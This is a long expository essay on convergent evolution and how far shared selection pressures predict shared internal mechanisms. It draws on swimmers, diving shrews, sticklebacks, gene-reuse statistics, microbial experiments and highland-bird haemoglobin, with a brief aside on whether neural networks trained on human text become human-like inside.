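# Convergent evolution and the prediction of internal mechanisms from selection pressures

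## Convergence, function and mechanism

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lines of descent. In the textbook case, sharks and dolphins both have a smooth body that tapers at each end, a fin on the back and a crescent-shaped tail. Yet their last common ancestor lived more than 400 million years ago, and dolphins descend from land mammals that took to the water about 50 million years ago. They have much less in common internally. Sharks have skeletons of cartilage, draw oxygen from the water through gills and beat their tails from side to side, while dolphins have bones, breathe air and beat their tails up and down. Any fast swimmer has to overcome drag, which largely explains their similar shape. It is harder to say how much drag explains about their internal anatomy, and people now ask a similar question about AI models that learn from human writing.

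Swimmers that converged on the same body plan also converged on some of their internal anatomy. In *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales, and tunas*, Motani and Shimada (2023) compared the vertebrae of four groups with a tuna-like body plan: tunas, whales (including dolphins), the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs, and lamnid sharks, the family that includes the great white. All four share three features of the backbone. The first is thickness. The widest vertebra averages 9.1% of the length of the tail stem in these animals, against 4.9% in the other swimmers measured. A thick backbone steadies the body, and the other two features make the joint just ahead of the tail fin more flexible, so all three plausibly serve the same style of swimming.

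Only lamnid sharks and ichthyosaurs have a run of wedge-shaped vertebrae that holds the tail fin at a fixed angle. They are the two groups whose backbone bends into one lobe of the tail fin. Whales lack this bend, so the wedges would not be useful to them. Fast swimming therefore predicts nothing about gills or lungs, and it predicts only some of the internal parts that do mechanical work in swimming, where the inherited body layout makes those parts useful.

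### Terms

A *lineage* is a line of descent that evolves separately from others. A *selection pressure* is a feature of the environment that makes some variants do better than others. Drag is one for fast swimmers. A trait's *function* is what it does that selection favours, and its *mechanism* is the parts and interactions that produce that function. *Homology* is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. Bee and butterfly wings are homologous because both insects descend from a winged insect, whereas bee and bat wings evolved separately. Structures that evolved separately can still use the same inherited regulatory genes, which is called *deep homology*.

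A single name for a selection pressure can cover environments that differ in ways that matter for adaptation. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, studied ten populations of livebearing fishes that had separately colonised springs rich in hydrogen sulfide, a respiratory poison. For each of the 45 pairs of populations, they counted the genes whose activity in the gills had shifted convergently. They expected to find more of these genes in closely related pairs, but instead found more in pairs from springs with similar water chemistry and climate. The study covered only ten populations and one tissue, but it suggests that "lives in sulfide springs" was too coarse a description of what these fishes had adapted to.

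The most troublesome term is "parallel", which has several definitions. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026) trace its history in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*. Anatomists of the late 1800s wrote of parallelism when close relatives resembled each other and of convergence when distant ones did, but they did not settle how close the relatives had to be. A later criterion is whether both lineages started from the same ancestral state. Another, which goes back to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, is whether homologous developmental machinery produced the similar traits. Geneticists use the term more narrowly still. Zhou, Seim and Gladyshev (2015), in *Convergent evolution of marine mammals is associated with distinct substitutions*, call a change parallel when separate lineages end up with the same new amino acid at the same position in a protein.

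Scossa and colleagues drop the division between convergent and parallel evolution and call both convergence. Here, too, *convergence* is the general term, and *parallel evolution* means convergence between lineages that started from the same or a very similar ancestral state. Neither term implies anything about mechanism, because evidence, rather than a definition, should settle whether the lineages share one.

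### Four levels

Some small moles and shrews that hunt under water illustrate how "similar" can mean several things. A diving mammal depends on the oxygen it carries. Its muscles store part of that oxygen on a protein called myoglobin, and animals with more myoglobin can dive for longer. But proteins tend to clump when crowded. Molecules with the same electric charge repel one another, so a higher net surface charge on myoglobin lets muscle hold more myoglobin.

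He, Eastman and colleagues examined the myoglobin gene in 55 species of moles, shrews and their relatives and reconstructed its ancestral versions (*Myoglobin primary structure reveals multiple convergent transitions to semi-aquatic life*, 2021). They concluded that semi-aquatic life had evolved five times. Myoglobin's net charge is between 2.07 and 3.07 in the divers and between −0.46 and 0.63 in species that live on the ground.

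| Level | What it describes | The five diving lineages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | What selection favours | Same: staying under water for longer |
| General strategy | How the body achieves it, in outline | Same: more oxygen stored in muscle |
| Component parts | Which parts do the work, and which property of them changed | Same: myoglobin, with a higher surface charge |
| Exact changes | What precisely changed in those parts | Different amino-acid replacements in each lineage |

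On the last row, the American water shrew has three amino acid replacements that each raise the protein's charge, at positions 122, 132 and 136. The star-nosed mole gained charge at positions 53 and 128 and lost some at 129. Two lineages sometimes changed at the same position but to different amino acids, as the star-nosed mole and the European water shrew did at 53. The outcome, according to He and colleagues, is "predictable at the protein level but underpinned by unpredictable genotypic evolution".

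The table simplifies the evidence slightly. Direct evidence of larger oxygen stores in muscle comes only from the star-nosed mole and the American water shrew; in the other three lineages, larger stores are inferred from myoglobin's charge. Exact changes also sometimes repeat. The water shrew's replacement of serine with lysine at position 132 arose separately in the ancestor of most living moles, which probably dug and did not dive. Inheritance explains much of the match in component parts. These animals all inherited a single myoglobin gene from a common ancestor, so the protein is homologous and only its raised charge is convergent.

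The strategy could also have differed. An animal can stay underwater longer by using oxygen more slowly, and many marine mammals do this as well as storing more oxygen.

Larger divers also converged more in body than in gene sequence. Zhou and colleagues compared the genes of whales, seals and manatees, whose ancestors entered the sea separately. They found 133 positions at which all three groups had acquired the same new amino acid, but only two of those changes were absent from all 57 land mammals in the comparison. That count probably understates convergence, because with so many land species, at least one is likely to share almost any change by chance. However, of the 70 genes with the strongest statistical signs of adaptation to water, only 5.7% had an identical change in all three groups, and most had changed differently in each.

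### Gould and Conway Morris

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some distant point and letting it run again. He expected a very different result because of *contingency*, the dependence of an outcome on earlier events or on features that a lineage already has. Wong's *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability* collects Gould's descriptions of this thought experiment, which come in two versions. In one, the replay starts from an identical point but turns out differently because different mutations and accidents occur. In the other, the replay starts from a slightly different point, and the consequences of that difference grow.

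Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, drew on much of the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution*, Conway Morris (2010) calls evolution "remarkably predictable" and argues that it has few workable options. By his count, flight evolved at least twice and perhaps four times among the theropod dinosaurs, so something like a bird was always likely.

The two sides interpret one laboratory experiment differently. Richard Lenski's group has kept twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving for tens of thousands of generations. After more than 30,000 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate, and the group presented this as a case of historical contingency. Conway Morris accepts that the mutations were a fluke but still finds the contingency "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can already use citrate,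 and wild *E. coli* can do so with the help of plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria.

Both sides are right about the citrate because they are describing different outcomes. Wong treats contingency as a matter of degree, measured by the probability that a given outcome evolves across a stated range of evolutionary scenarios. That probability depends on how finely one describes the outcome. Let E be an exact outcome and C a coarser description that E satisfies. Every replay that yields E also yields C, so P(C) ≥ P(E). If many exact outcomes satisfy C, then P(C) can be close to 1 while the probability of each exact outcome is close to 0.

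Laboratory evolution can show the same pattern. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, describes eight yeast populations that evolved in a medium with little sulfate. Within about 200 generations, all eight had raised their fitness by at least half. The experimenters sequenced 16 clones and found that 15 carried extra copies of the same gene, which encodes a protein that transports sulfate. The copied stretch of DNA began and ended at different places in each clone and ranged from 2,500 to over 40,000 DNA letters in length. The repeated copying of one gene is consistent with Conway Morris's view that evolution is repeatable, though the different breakpoints leave room for Gould's emphasis on chance.

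Distinguishing levels of description does not settle the whole dispute. Gould's claim covered large outcomes as well as small ones. He placed *Pikaia*, a Cambrian animal, near the root of the vertebrates, and argued that if it had died out, there would have been no vertebrates at all. A fast swimmer with a shark's outline might still have evolved, with insides unlike those of any shark or dolphin. This part of the dispute is about how coarse a description has to be before the outcome becomes likely, and no one can rerun evolution from the Cambrian to find out.

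A failure to converge does not prove that chance was at work, since Tobler and colleagues point out that unnoticed differences in genes or habitat can also cause it. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, allow for both selection's power to find the few good solutions and accidents such as the order in which mutations appear. Losos adds, in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, that collecting more examples of convergence and of its absence no longer helps, and that the useful question is why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

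### Multiple realization

Philosophers speak of *multiple realization* when different mechanisms produce the same function. Hilary Putnam used the idea in 1967 against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were one particular physical state, Putnam argued, then a mammal, a reptile and an octopus would all have to be in that state whenever they were in pain. It seemed far more likely that they feel the same pain despite having different brains. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to every science other than physics. One of Fodor's examples was money. A banknote and a signed cheque share no physical property that matters, yet economic laws cover payments made with either. If this holds generally, knowing a function tells us almost nothing about the mechanism.

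William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in "Multiple Realizability Revisited" (1999) that much of the argument's force comes from describing mental states coarsely, so that a human and an octopus both count as hungry, while describing brains finely, so that any two differ. An equally fine description of hunger would separate the human's from the octopus's, since the two animals look for food and eat it in quite different ways, and an equally coarse description of their brains might count those as alike too. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists match brain areas across species, and rely on the match whenever they study a monkey's vision to learn about a person's.

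Diving moles and shrews show how easily function and mechanism can be described at different levels of detail. They seem to share a function but not a mechanism if the function is "dives for longer" and the mechanism is a list of amino acids. When both are described coarsely, the mechanism is also the same, namely more charge on myoglobin. A detailed description of both shows that the functions differ too, since the species with the highest charges, the Russian desman (a large aquatic mole) and the European water shrew, are also exceptional divers.

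The objection does not explain away every case, though. Replacing a negatively charged amino acid with a neutral one raises a protein's charge by one unit, and so does replacing a neutral one with a positive one. The function is described to the exact unit here, but the mechanisms still differ.

A claim that two mechanisms match or differ therefore needs to state its level of detail, and the comparison needs to use the same level for function and mechanism and for every pair of lineages. Otherwise the numbers are misleading. For example, the five diving lineages show complete convergence if we count shared proteins, but almost no convergence if we count shared amino-acid replacements.

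### Trained networks

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetical function that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Its *weights*, of which a large model has billions, set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. Training starts from random weights. A language model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. An algorithm then calculates how L would change with each weight w and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce L, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Over trillions of tokens the network becomes good at predicting text. It also acquires *representations*, patterns of activity across its units that encode the input, which no one designs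 by hand. The training objective and the text together act as a selection pressure. People ask whether the resulting network is human-like inside because human minds produced most of the text, and one way to predict what a person will write next is to compute something like what that person computed. Some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as intended, have used convergent evolution to argue about this question. The loss, however, depends only on p, so two networks that give the same probabilities get the same loss even if their internal mechanisms differ.

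## How often separate lineages reuse the same genes

Separate lineages under the same selection pressure often evolve through changes in the same genes, though they don't have to. Threespine sticklebacks are small fish that have repeatedly moved from the sea into fresh water, where many populations have lost most of their bony armour plates. *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations* (Conte, Arnegard and colleagues, 2012) notes that every known case of this loss involves the same major gene, *Eda*.

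*Gene reuse* means that the same gene takes part in separate cases of adaptation, though not necessarily through the same mutation. The diving moles and shrews reused the myoglobin gene, but each lineage changed it differently. Gene reuse is a limited kind of shared mechanism. Two groups of electric fishes, one African and one South American, separately changed the same regions of a sodium-channel gene that makes their electric organs excitable, but this does not show whether their brains use the same algorithm to control the discharge. All the figures below count shared genes, so they do not directly measure shared algorithms either.

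### Finding the genes

In a genetic cross, researchers mate animals or plants that have evolved a trait with others that keep the ancestral form, then look for stretches of DNA associated with the trait in the hybrid offspring. This method covers the whole genome and estimates how much each stretch contributes to the trait, but one stretch can hold many genes. When the stretches from two lineages overlap, researchers often count this as one reused gene, although the lineages might have used different neighbouring genes. This inflates the estimate of gene reuse. Sampling error in the estimated contributions has the opposite effect, because it makes two lineages look less alike than they are.

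In a candidate-gene test, researchers choose a gene they already suspect and check whether its variants are associated with the trait. The result is yes or no, so a gene with a small effect in both lineages counts as much as one that accounts for nearly all of the change in the trait. Conte and colleagues also suspect that researchers are less likely to publish negative results. Both problems inflate estimates of reuse, although a weak test can also miss a gene that affects the trait.

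Researchers can scan genomes for reused genes without first choosing a trait to study. They sequence populations from two environments and look for genes that differ between them far more than most genes do. One scan compared ten marine sticklebacks with ten from streams and found about 200 places in the genome that consistently separated the two groups. In one pair of populations that the same team studied more closely, 35% of the regions that seemed to have adapted differently also separated marine from stream fish around the northern hemisphere. Scans can detect genes with small effects, but they do not show what the genes do, so two lineages might have changed the same gene for different reasons.

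Chaturvedi, Digumarthi and Setia (2025), in *Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation*, describe further sources of error in scans. Parents pass on DNA in blocks, so a gene can stand out only because it lies next to one under selection. A scan can miss real reuse if a trait depends on many genes of small effect. *Epistasis*, the dependence of a mutation's effect on the rest of the genome, can also hide a gene's contribution.

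### Conte and colleagues' estimate

Well-known examples are a poor guide to how common gene reuse is, because a striking repeat attracts more attention than a failure to repeat. Conte and colleagues therefore searched a database for evolutionary studies involving genes whose titles contained a form of "parallel" or "converg-", and found 1,612 publications. They kept only original studies of wild populations, and only traits of the whole organism, because a trait defined as a change in a protein already determines which gene is involved. Researchers also had to have known of the trait's repeated evolution before finding its genetic basis, and to have had good evidence of which form came first. Only 25 papers met these criteria. Conte and colleagues left out famous cases that the search had missed, including several involving the pigment gene *Mc1r*, because adding them would have biased the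 sample toward reuse.

They measured the overlap between two lineages with an index called proportional similarity:

PS = Σᵢ min(pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂)

Here pᵢ₁ is gene i's share of the evolved change in the first lineage, and pᵢ₂ is its share in the second. The shares in each lineage add up to 1, so PS is 0 if the lineages have no genes in common and 1 if they use the same genes in the same proportions. Suppose three genes account for 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the change in one species, and for 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in another. The smaller shares for each gene are 0.5, 0 and 0.1, which add up to a PS of 0.6. To add a more distant species, one first averages the shares of these two, which gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the third species has shares of 0, 0.8 and 0.2, its PS with that average is 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

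In candidate-gene tests, which do not measure each gene's contribution, p is the proportion of a species' populations in which the gene plays a part. Conte and colleagues interpret PS as the probability of gene reuse. A second index, based on random draws of genes, gave nearly identical results.

| Estimated probability of gene reuse | Genetic crosses | Candidate genes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 0.32 | 0.55 |
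| Populations that evolved from the same ancestral form | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Lineages that evolved from different ancestral forms | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Youngest common ancestors | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Common ancestor about 100 million years ago | about 0.1 | about 0.4 |

The two overall means have standard errors of 0.10 and 0.08, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance. The decline with age is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04 in a one-tailed test). The correlation between PS and the age of the common ancestor is also weak (−0.25). Age accounts for only about 6% of the variation in reuse, so the time since two lineages separated is a poor predictor of whether they used the same gene.

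Even so, a reuse probability of 0.32 is high. If n genes were equally likely to supply a change, two lineages would use the same one with probability 1/n, so 0.32 corresponds to about three equally likely genes, and 0.55 to about two. Far more genes than that can often affect a trait. In flowers, nine enzymes make the anthocyanin pigments. Geneticists have found 69 spontaneous mutations that change the intensity of the colour, 37 in the genes for five of these enzymes and 32 in genes that regulate the pathway. Yet in all seven cases in which researchers mapped an evolved difference in intensity, the change was in a regulatory gene, and in five of them it was the same type of regulatory gene.

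### Why close relatives reuse more genes

Close relatives often adapt using the same version of a gene, or *allele*. Populations contain *standing variation*, which is the set of different alleles already present before the environment changes. The marine ancestors of freshwater sticklebacks probably carried the low-armour allele of *Eda*, so selection in a new lake or stream could make it common without a new mutation. MacPherson and Nuismer (2017) modelled adaptation from standing variation and found that two populations are more likely to use the same genes when selection is stronger and the populations are larger.

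Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the "transporter" hypothesis, in which freshwater sticklebacks sometimes breed with marine ones and pass such alleles back into the sea. Marine fish that later colonise a lake bring the alleles with them. If this is right, many freshwater populations inherited the same *Eda* allele from a shared source, so its presence in all of them is only weak evidence that an unrelated fish under the same pressure would also change *Eda*.

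Relatives that share no useful alleles still have similar genetic backgrounds. A mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genome, so one that helps a species will probably help its close relatives too. Over time the genes and their interactions change, and some genes disappear. *Clonal interference and genomic repair during strain coexistence in the gut* describes two strains of *E. coli* that evolved together in mice. Both strains acquired mutations in nine of the same genes or pathways, but in five of the eight mice, one strain acquired a mutation in a gene that the other lacked.

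More recent evidence supports the effect of relatedness, but mainly among lineages that separated recently. Bohutínská and Peichel (2024), in *Divergence time shapes gene reuse during repeated adaptation*, reviewed genome scans of 28 sets of wild lineages. Among the 14 sets whose lineages had separated less than a million generations ago, ten showed less reuse between more distant relatives, and none showed more. In the 14 older sets, reuse fell with distance in four, rose in four and had no clear trend in six.

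The review's explanation is that the causes of gene reuse, such as shared alleles and similar gene functions, decline at different speeds. In theory, two separated populations lose their shared alleles within a number of generations equal to about nine times the effective population size (roughly the number of breeding individuals). For the species in the review, most shared alleles would be gone within the first few million generations. Gene functions can change much more slowly. About half of the essential genes in yeast are still interchangeable with their human counterparts after more than a billion years. There may therefore be a long period when lineages no longer share alleles but their genes still do much the same things, so that further divergence would have little effect on how often they reuse genes. Comparisons across older splits are also harder to do well. Whales, for example,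 have no close relatives on land, so researchers have to compare them with cows.

Some butterflies and moths have reused the same genes even though their lineages separated far too long ago for them to share alleles. More than 100 species in tropical America have converged on a few "tiger" patterns of orange, black and yellow that warn predators. *Genetic parallelism underpins convergent mimicry coloration in Lepidoptera across 120 million years* (Ben Chehida, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of the butterfly species and a day-flying moth, whose lineages separated between about 1 and 120 million years ago. Most of the pattern differences within the butterfly species mapped to DNA near two genes, *ivory* and *optix*. In four species, the variants associated with a yellow forewing band lie in the same non-coding part of *ivory*, but the DNA sequences there do not clearly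 resemble one another. Ben Chehida and colleagues also found little sign that close relatives had acquired the alleles by interbreeding.

One likely reason for this repetition is that *ivory* produces a small RNA that represses several pigment genes at once, so changing where *ivory* is active can alter a whole pattern. The evidence from the moth is weaker because its pattern is associated with a flipped stretch of DNA, about a million letters long, that contains several other genes as well as *ivory*. One butterfly pattern, on the forewing tip, mapped to a different part of the genome.

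Very distantly related lineages may not reuse the same genes at all. Bohutínská and Peichel compared genes that seem to have helped *Heliconius* butterflies and *Arabidopsis* plants adapt to high altitude. The two lineages separated about 1.6 billion years ago. About 40% of the butterfly genes have recognisable counterparts in the plants, but none of those counterparts were among the genes identified in the plants. Altitude probably poses different problems for a plant and a butterfly, so evolutionary distance may not fully explain the lack of reuse.

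### Comparing overlap with chance

Two long lists of genes will usually share some by chance. Yeaman, Gerstein and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying how constraints limit the diversity of viable routes to adaptation*, illustrate this problem using lodgepole pine and interior spruce, which have both adapted to cold winters in western North America. Of 9,891 genes that could be compared, 50 showed strong signs of adaptation to winter cold in the pine and 121 in the spruce. Five were on both lists.

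Five out of the 166 genes on either list is 3%, which sounds negligible. This fraction, the number of shared genes divided by the number on either list, is the Jaccard index, and many genome scans report it. But if every gene were equally likely to be on each list, the expected overlap would be only

50 × 121 / 9,891 ≈ 0.61 genes.

The observed overlap is about eight times what chance would produce. Yeaman and colleagues measure this excess with an index, C_hyper, which is the observed overlap minus the expected overlap, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. For the conifers, C_hyper is 5.6, and the probability of five or more shared genes by chance is 0.00034. As a check, they compared genes linked to winter cold in one species with genes linked to a different climate variable in the other, and found no significant excess.

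The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many genes are available for adaptation. Two random draws of 50 and 121 genes would share five on average if they came from a pool of 50 × 121 / 5 = 1,210 genes, about 12% of the genes compared. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only five shared genes, and it assumes that every gene in the pool is equally likely to contribute.

Neither PS nor the Jaccard index accounts for the genes that could have changed but did not, so Conte and colleagues' averages include no baseline for the overlap expected by chance. Two lineages are very unlikely to change in the same gene out of thousands by chance, but broad stretches of DNA identified through genetic crosses will overlap by chance more often.

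The choice of baseline also affects what an excess means. In one experiment, yeast populations evolved resistance to the antifungal drug nystatin through 20 separate mutations, all in four genes. C_hyper is 32.5 against the whole yeast genome of 6,604 genes, but only 0.35 if we assume that no other genes could provide resistance. The lower value is still statistically significant. Under this assumption, most of the repetition arises because few genes can provide resistance, and a little because evolution favours some of those genes over others. But the assumption is probably too strict, since a yeast database lists five more genes whose loss increases resistance to nystatin.

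Accounting for chance can also change how close and distant relatives compare. Sémon and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of convergent evolution in rodent adaptations to arid environments*, measured gene activity in the kidneys of 33 rodent species, some of which had separately adapted to dry habitats. They found 41 genes whose activity differed consistently between dry and wetter habitats across all the rodents, and 744 in the subfamily that includes mice and rats. These counts were 30.0 and 31.7 times the numbers expected by chance, so the two groups were nearly the same by that measure.

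A more direct test did find more convergence between closely related lineages. It also found more in lineages that had lived in dry places longer, perhaps because more of their traits had adapted. However, these results concern gene activity, which can change without a mutation in that gene. Some of the pattern also comes from differences in the proportions of cell types in the kidneys.

Chaturvedi and colleagues add that the standard test of overlap treats genes as independent, although neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together, which can make the overlap look more significant than it is. They also note that few studies measure how often lineages reuse the same allele, a stricter kind of repetition.

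### Replaying evolution with microbes

Laboratory experiments can remove several of these complications. If every population starts from the same cell and is kept in the same environment, the populations have the same genetic background and no standing variation to share. For *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence*, Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues (2012) started 115 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor and kept them for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, the highest temperature at which they could persist. They sequenced one descendant from each population and left out one line that had developed an unusually high mutation rate. The other 114 had about 11 mutations each.

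| Level of comparison | Average share in common between two lines |
| --- | --- |
| Individual mutations | 2.6% |
| Genes | 20.2% |
| Operons (neighbouring genes that a cell switches on together) | 24.5% |
| Functional units (such as the parts of one protein complex) | 31.5% |

Some of this increase is automatic, because any two lines with the same mutation also share the mutated gene. But chance cannot explain how often some genes recurred. The gene *ybaL* mutated in 65 lines, in many different ways, and many of these mutations probably disabled it. There are usually many ways to break a gene, so lines could easily share a mutated gene without sharing the mutation. Genes that kept working also had many useful mutations, which surprised Tenaillon and colleagues. They estimated that the frequently mutated genes had at least 850 sites where a mutation could have been beneficial.

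The lines also followed at least two routes. Every line had a mutation in the genes for the core of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, or in *rho*, whose protein stops the copying. Lines with one tended not to have the other. Each route made different later mutations likely, which suggests that the first mutation changed how beneficial later ones were. On average, the two routes led to equal fitness. Tenaillon and colleagues put *rho* and the polymerase in the same functional unit, so all 114 lines had a mutation in that unit.

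Two lines of bacteria adapting to heat shared only about 20% of their mutated genes, even though they began as identical cells. Conte and colleagues estimated a much higher figure, 0.8, for wild populations with recent common ancestors, but that estimate gives more weight to genes with large effects on a single trait. The bacterial figure counts all mutated genes equally and covers everything that heat might affect. The bacteria also had no standing variation, which probably supplies much of the reuse in young wild populations.

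How often lineages reuse the same genes also depends on the selection pressure. When Toprak and colleagues evolved *E. coli* under increasing doses of antibiotics, the mutations that gave resistance to trimethoprim were all in one gene and the DNA that controls it. Resistance to two other drugs involved about a dozen genes. In *Parallel genetic adaptation across environments differing in mode of growth or resource* (2018), Turner, Marshall and Cooper grew a different bacterium with either plenty of carbon or little, and either floating freely or in a film on a surface. Populations that shared at least one of these conditions ended up more similar genetically than those that shared neither, but not every shared condition led to the same genetic changes.

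The effect of population size is less clear. A survey of experiments with bacteria and yeast found more repetition in larger populations. But Vogwill, Phillips and colleagues repeatedly reduced hundreds of bacterial populations to different sizes and found no effect on repetition across the whole genome (*Divergent evolution peaks under intermediate population bottlenecks during bacterial experimental evolution*, 2016). The reductions did affect which genes provided resistance to an antibiotic.

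Even in a controlled experiment, repetition is not always due to selection. Long genes have more places where a mutation can occur, and some DNA mutates more easily, so some genes would mutate repeatedly even if no change were useful. Synonymous mutations, which change a gene's DNA but not its protein, help to separate the two causes. Selection mostly doesn't affect them, so their distribution shows where mutations tend to arise. Peer Community In's *A new statistical tool to identify the determinant of parallel evolution* describes a test of this approach on 40 yeast populations. The synonymous mutations fitted a model with an even mutation rate along the genome, in which longer genes get more mutations. The mutations that did change proteins fitted only when the model also made some changes more likely to spread than others.

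A similar analysis of two microbial experiments estimated how much repetition arose because some genes mutate more easily than others. This contribution was about 10% as large as the variation associated with selection in one experiment and about 45% as large in the other.

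## Proteins that gain the same function through different changes

Two lineages can reuse a gene and still alter its protein in different ways, as the diving moles and shrews did with myoglobin. Studies of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, help to explain why. Many birds have separately moved into high mountains, and biologists have tested which amino-acid replacements changed how their haemoglobin works.

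### Haemoglobin at high altitude

Haemoglobin has to pick up oxygen in the lungs and release it in the tissues, so it can bind oxygen too tightly as well as too loosely. Biologists measure its oxygen affinity by P₅₀, the oxygen pressure at which half of its binding sites are full. A lower P₅₀ means a higher affinity. At oxygen pressure p, the fraction of full sites is roughly

pⁿ / (pⁿ + P₅₀ⁿ)

where n reflects how much one bound oxygen molecule helps the next one to bind. It is about 2 in the hummingbirds discussed below.

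Higher oxygen affinity reduces the amount of oxygen haemoglobin delivers in the lowlands but increases it where oxygen is very scarce. For example, if the oxygen pressure is 100 torr in the lungs and 15 torr in the tissues, haemoglobin with a P₅₀ of 32 torr delivers 73% of its full load on each trip, while higher-affinity haemoglobin with a P₅₀ of 20 torr delivers 60%. If thin air lowers the pressure in the lungs to 30 torr, the first delivers 29% and the second 33%.

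One team compared 28 pairs of closely related bird species or populations, with one member of each pair living at high altitude and the other lower down. The team purified the birds' haemoglobin and measured its P₅₀ with and without chloride and a phosphate compound, which imitate the small molecules that lower haemoglobin's affinity for oxygen inside red blood cells. In 22 of the 28 pairs, the highland bird's main haemoglobin had a significantly higher affinity for oxygen.

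Nearly all of the increase in the highland birds' haemoglobin-oxygen affinity came from higher intrinsic affinity, meaning that the protein itself bound oxygen more tightly. Most birds also make a second, less abundant haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly, but the team found no consistent trend towards highland birds making more of it. Reduced sensitivity to chloride and phosphate, which occurs in some high-altitude mammals, also contributed little. The same general strategy therefore evolved as repeatedly as the function did.

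The amino-acid changes were much less repeatable. In 1983 the biochemist Max Perutz predicted that haemoglobin usually adapts through "a few replacements at key positions", such as those that touch the oxygen-binding haem group. If so, highland birds should often share replacements. Many replacements occurred in more than one lineage, but the team tested their effects and found that only those at four sites had contributed to the repeated rise in affinity. Most of the increases came from replacements found in a single lineage, or from shared ones at positions Perutz would not have considered key.

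Natarajan, Projecto-Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Evolution of Hemoglobin Function in High-Altitude Andean Waterfowl Involves Limited Parallelism*, had reached a similar conclusion for ducks and geese. Exceptions include the yellow-billed pintail and the speckled teal, two Andean ducks whose highland populations have the same two affinity-raising replacements, according to *Introgressive Hybridization and Hypoxia Adaptation in High-Altitude Vertebrates*. Ducks of different species sometimes interbreed, though, so the shared replacements may not have arisen independently.

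### Epistasis within a protein

One of the four sites was position 83 in haemoglobin's β chain (β83). Several highland hummingbirds have the amino acid serine there, as does the black-throated flowerpiercer, a highland songbird. To test whether serine would have had the same effect in other birds, the team inferred ancestral haemoglobin sequences by comparing living birds, made the proteins in the laboratory and put serine at β83 in each one.

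| Reconstructed ancestor | Effect of serine at β83 on oxygen affinity |
| --- | --- |
| Hummingbirds | Increase |
| Flowerpiercers | Increase |
| Neoaves, the group containing most living birds | None detected |
| All living birds | None detected |

The hummingbird and flowerpiercer ancestors differed from the ancestor of all living birds at 18 and 32 amino-acid positions respectively. Some of those differences, which built up over about 100 million years, must have given serine its effect, an example of epistasis within a single protein. The earlier replacements may have had nothing to do with altitude, but they determined which later mutations could help a bird live in the highlands. Other highland birds may still be unable to benefit from serine, although the experiment tested only ancestral proteins.

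Epistasis can also reverse a mutation's effect. Projecto-Garcia, Natarajan and colleagues (2013), in *Repeated elevational transitions in hemoglobin function during the evolution of Andean hummingbirds*, studied β83 together with another site, β13. The ancestral protein in one group of hummingbirds had glycine (G) at both sites, and some highland species have serine (S) at both. Writing the amino acid at β13 first, we can measure epistasis as

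ε = (P_SS − P_GG) − [(P_SG − P_GG) + (P_GS − P_GG)]

where each P is the P₅₀ of that version of the protein. If the two replacements acted independently, their combined effect would be the sum of their separate effects, and ε would be zero. It was 12.9 torr, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.1 to 15.8.

Either serine alone raised the ancestral protein's affinity. But Projecto-Garcia and colleagues found that adding the second serine lowered affinity, though not to the ancestral level. Their structural model suggests that the effect reverses because phosphate settles in one place in the protein when the two sites match and in another when they differ. A biologist who tested β13 in only one of these proteins would have predicted the wrong direction for its effect in the other.

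### Sites that change repeatedly

The same changes are common within hummingbirds. Projecto-Garcia and colleagues sequenced the β-chain gene in 63 species and estimated that sites β13 and β83 had changed at least 17 times in total. The changes went in both directions as species moved up and down the mountains. The combination of amino acids at the two sites accounted for about half of the variation in the species' maximum elevation. Some close relatives may have inherited the same alleles from a variable ancestor, so the 17 changes may not all have been new mutations.

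Many other mutations can change haemoglobin's oxygen affinity, but those near the haem group often make the protein unstable or let its iron oxidise, which stops it from carrying oxygen. β13 and β83 are farther from the haem group, and mutations there can adjust affinity with fewer side effects. Hummingbird species also started from similar proteins, so a replacement that worked in one was likely to work in another.

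The hummingbirds complicate the claim that highland birds all use the same strategy. The highland Andean hillstar's P₅₀ is about 24% lower than the lowland speckled hummingbird's without chloride and phosphate, and about 37% lower with both present. Intrinsic affinity explains part of this difference, but Projecto-Garcia and colleagues attribute the main effect of the two sites to the way phosphate regulates the protein. The later survey of 28 pairs attributed the differences almost entirely to higher intrinsic affinity. That explanation summarizes the survey well but may be too simple for some of the birds in it.

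Similar forms of resistance to poisons occur in much more distantly related animals. Tetrodotoxin, which protects pufferfish and some newts, blocks the channels through which sodium enters nerve and muscle cells when they fire. In sensitive vertebrate channels, four negatively charged amino acids form a ring around the outer mouth of the pore. *Selectivity filters and cysteine-rich extracellular loops in voltage-gated sodium, calcium, and NALCN* describes how neutralising charges in this ring can make a channel resistant. Some garter snakes that eat toxic newts have lost one of these charges, and many invertebrates also lack negative charges in the ring.

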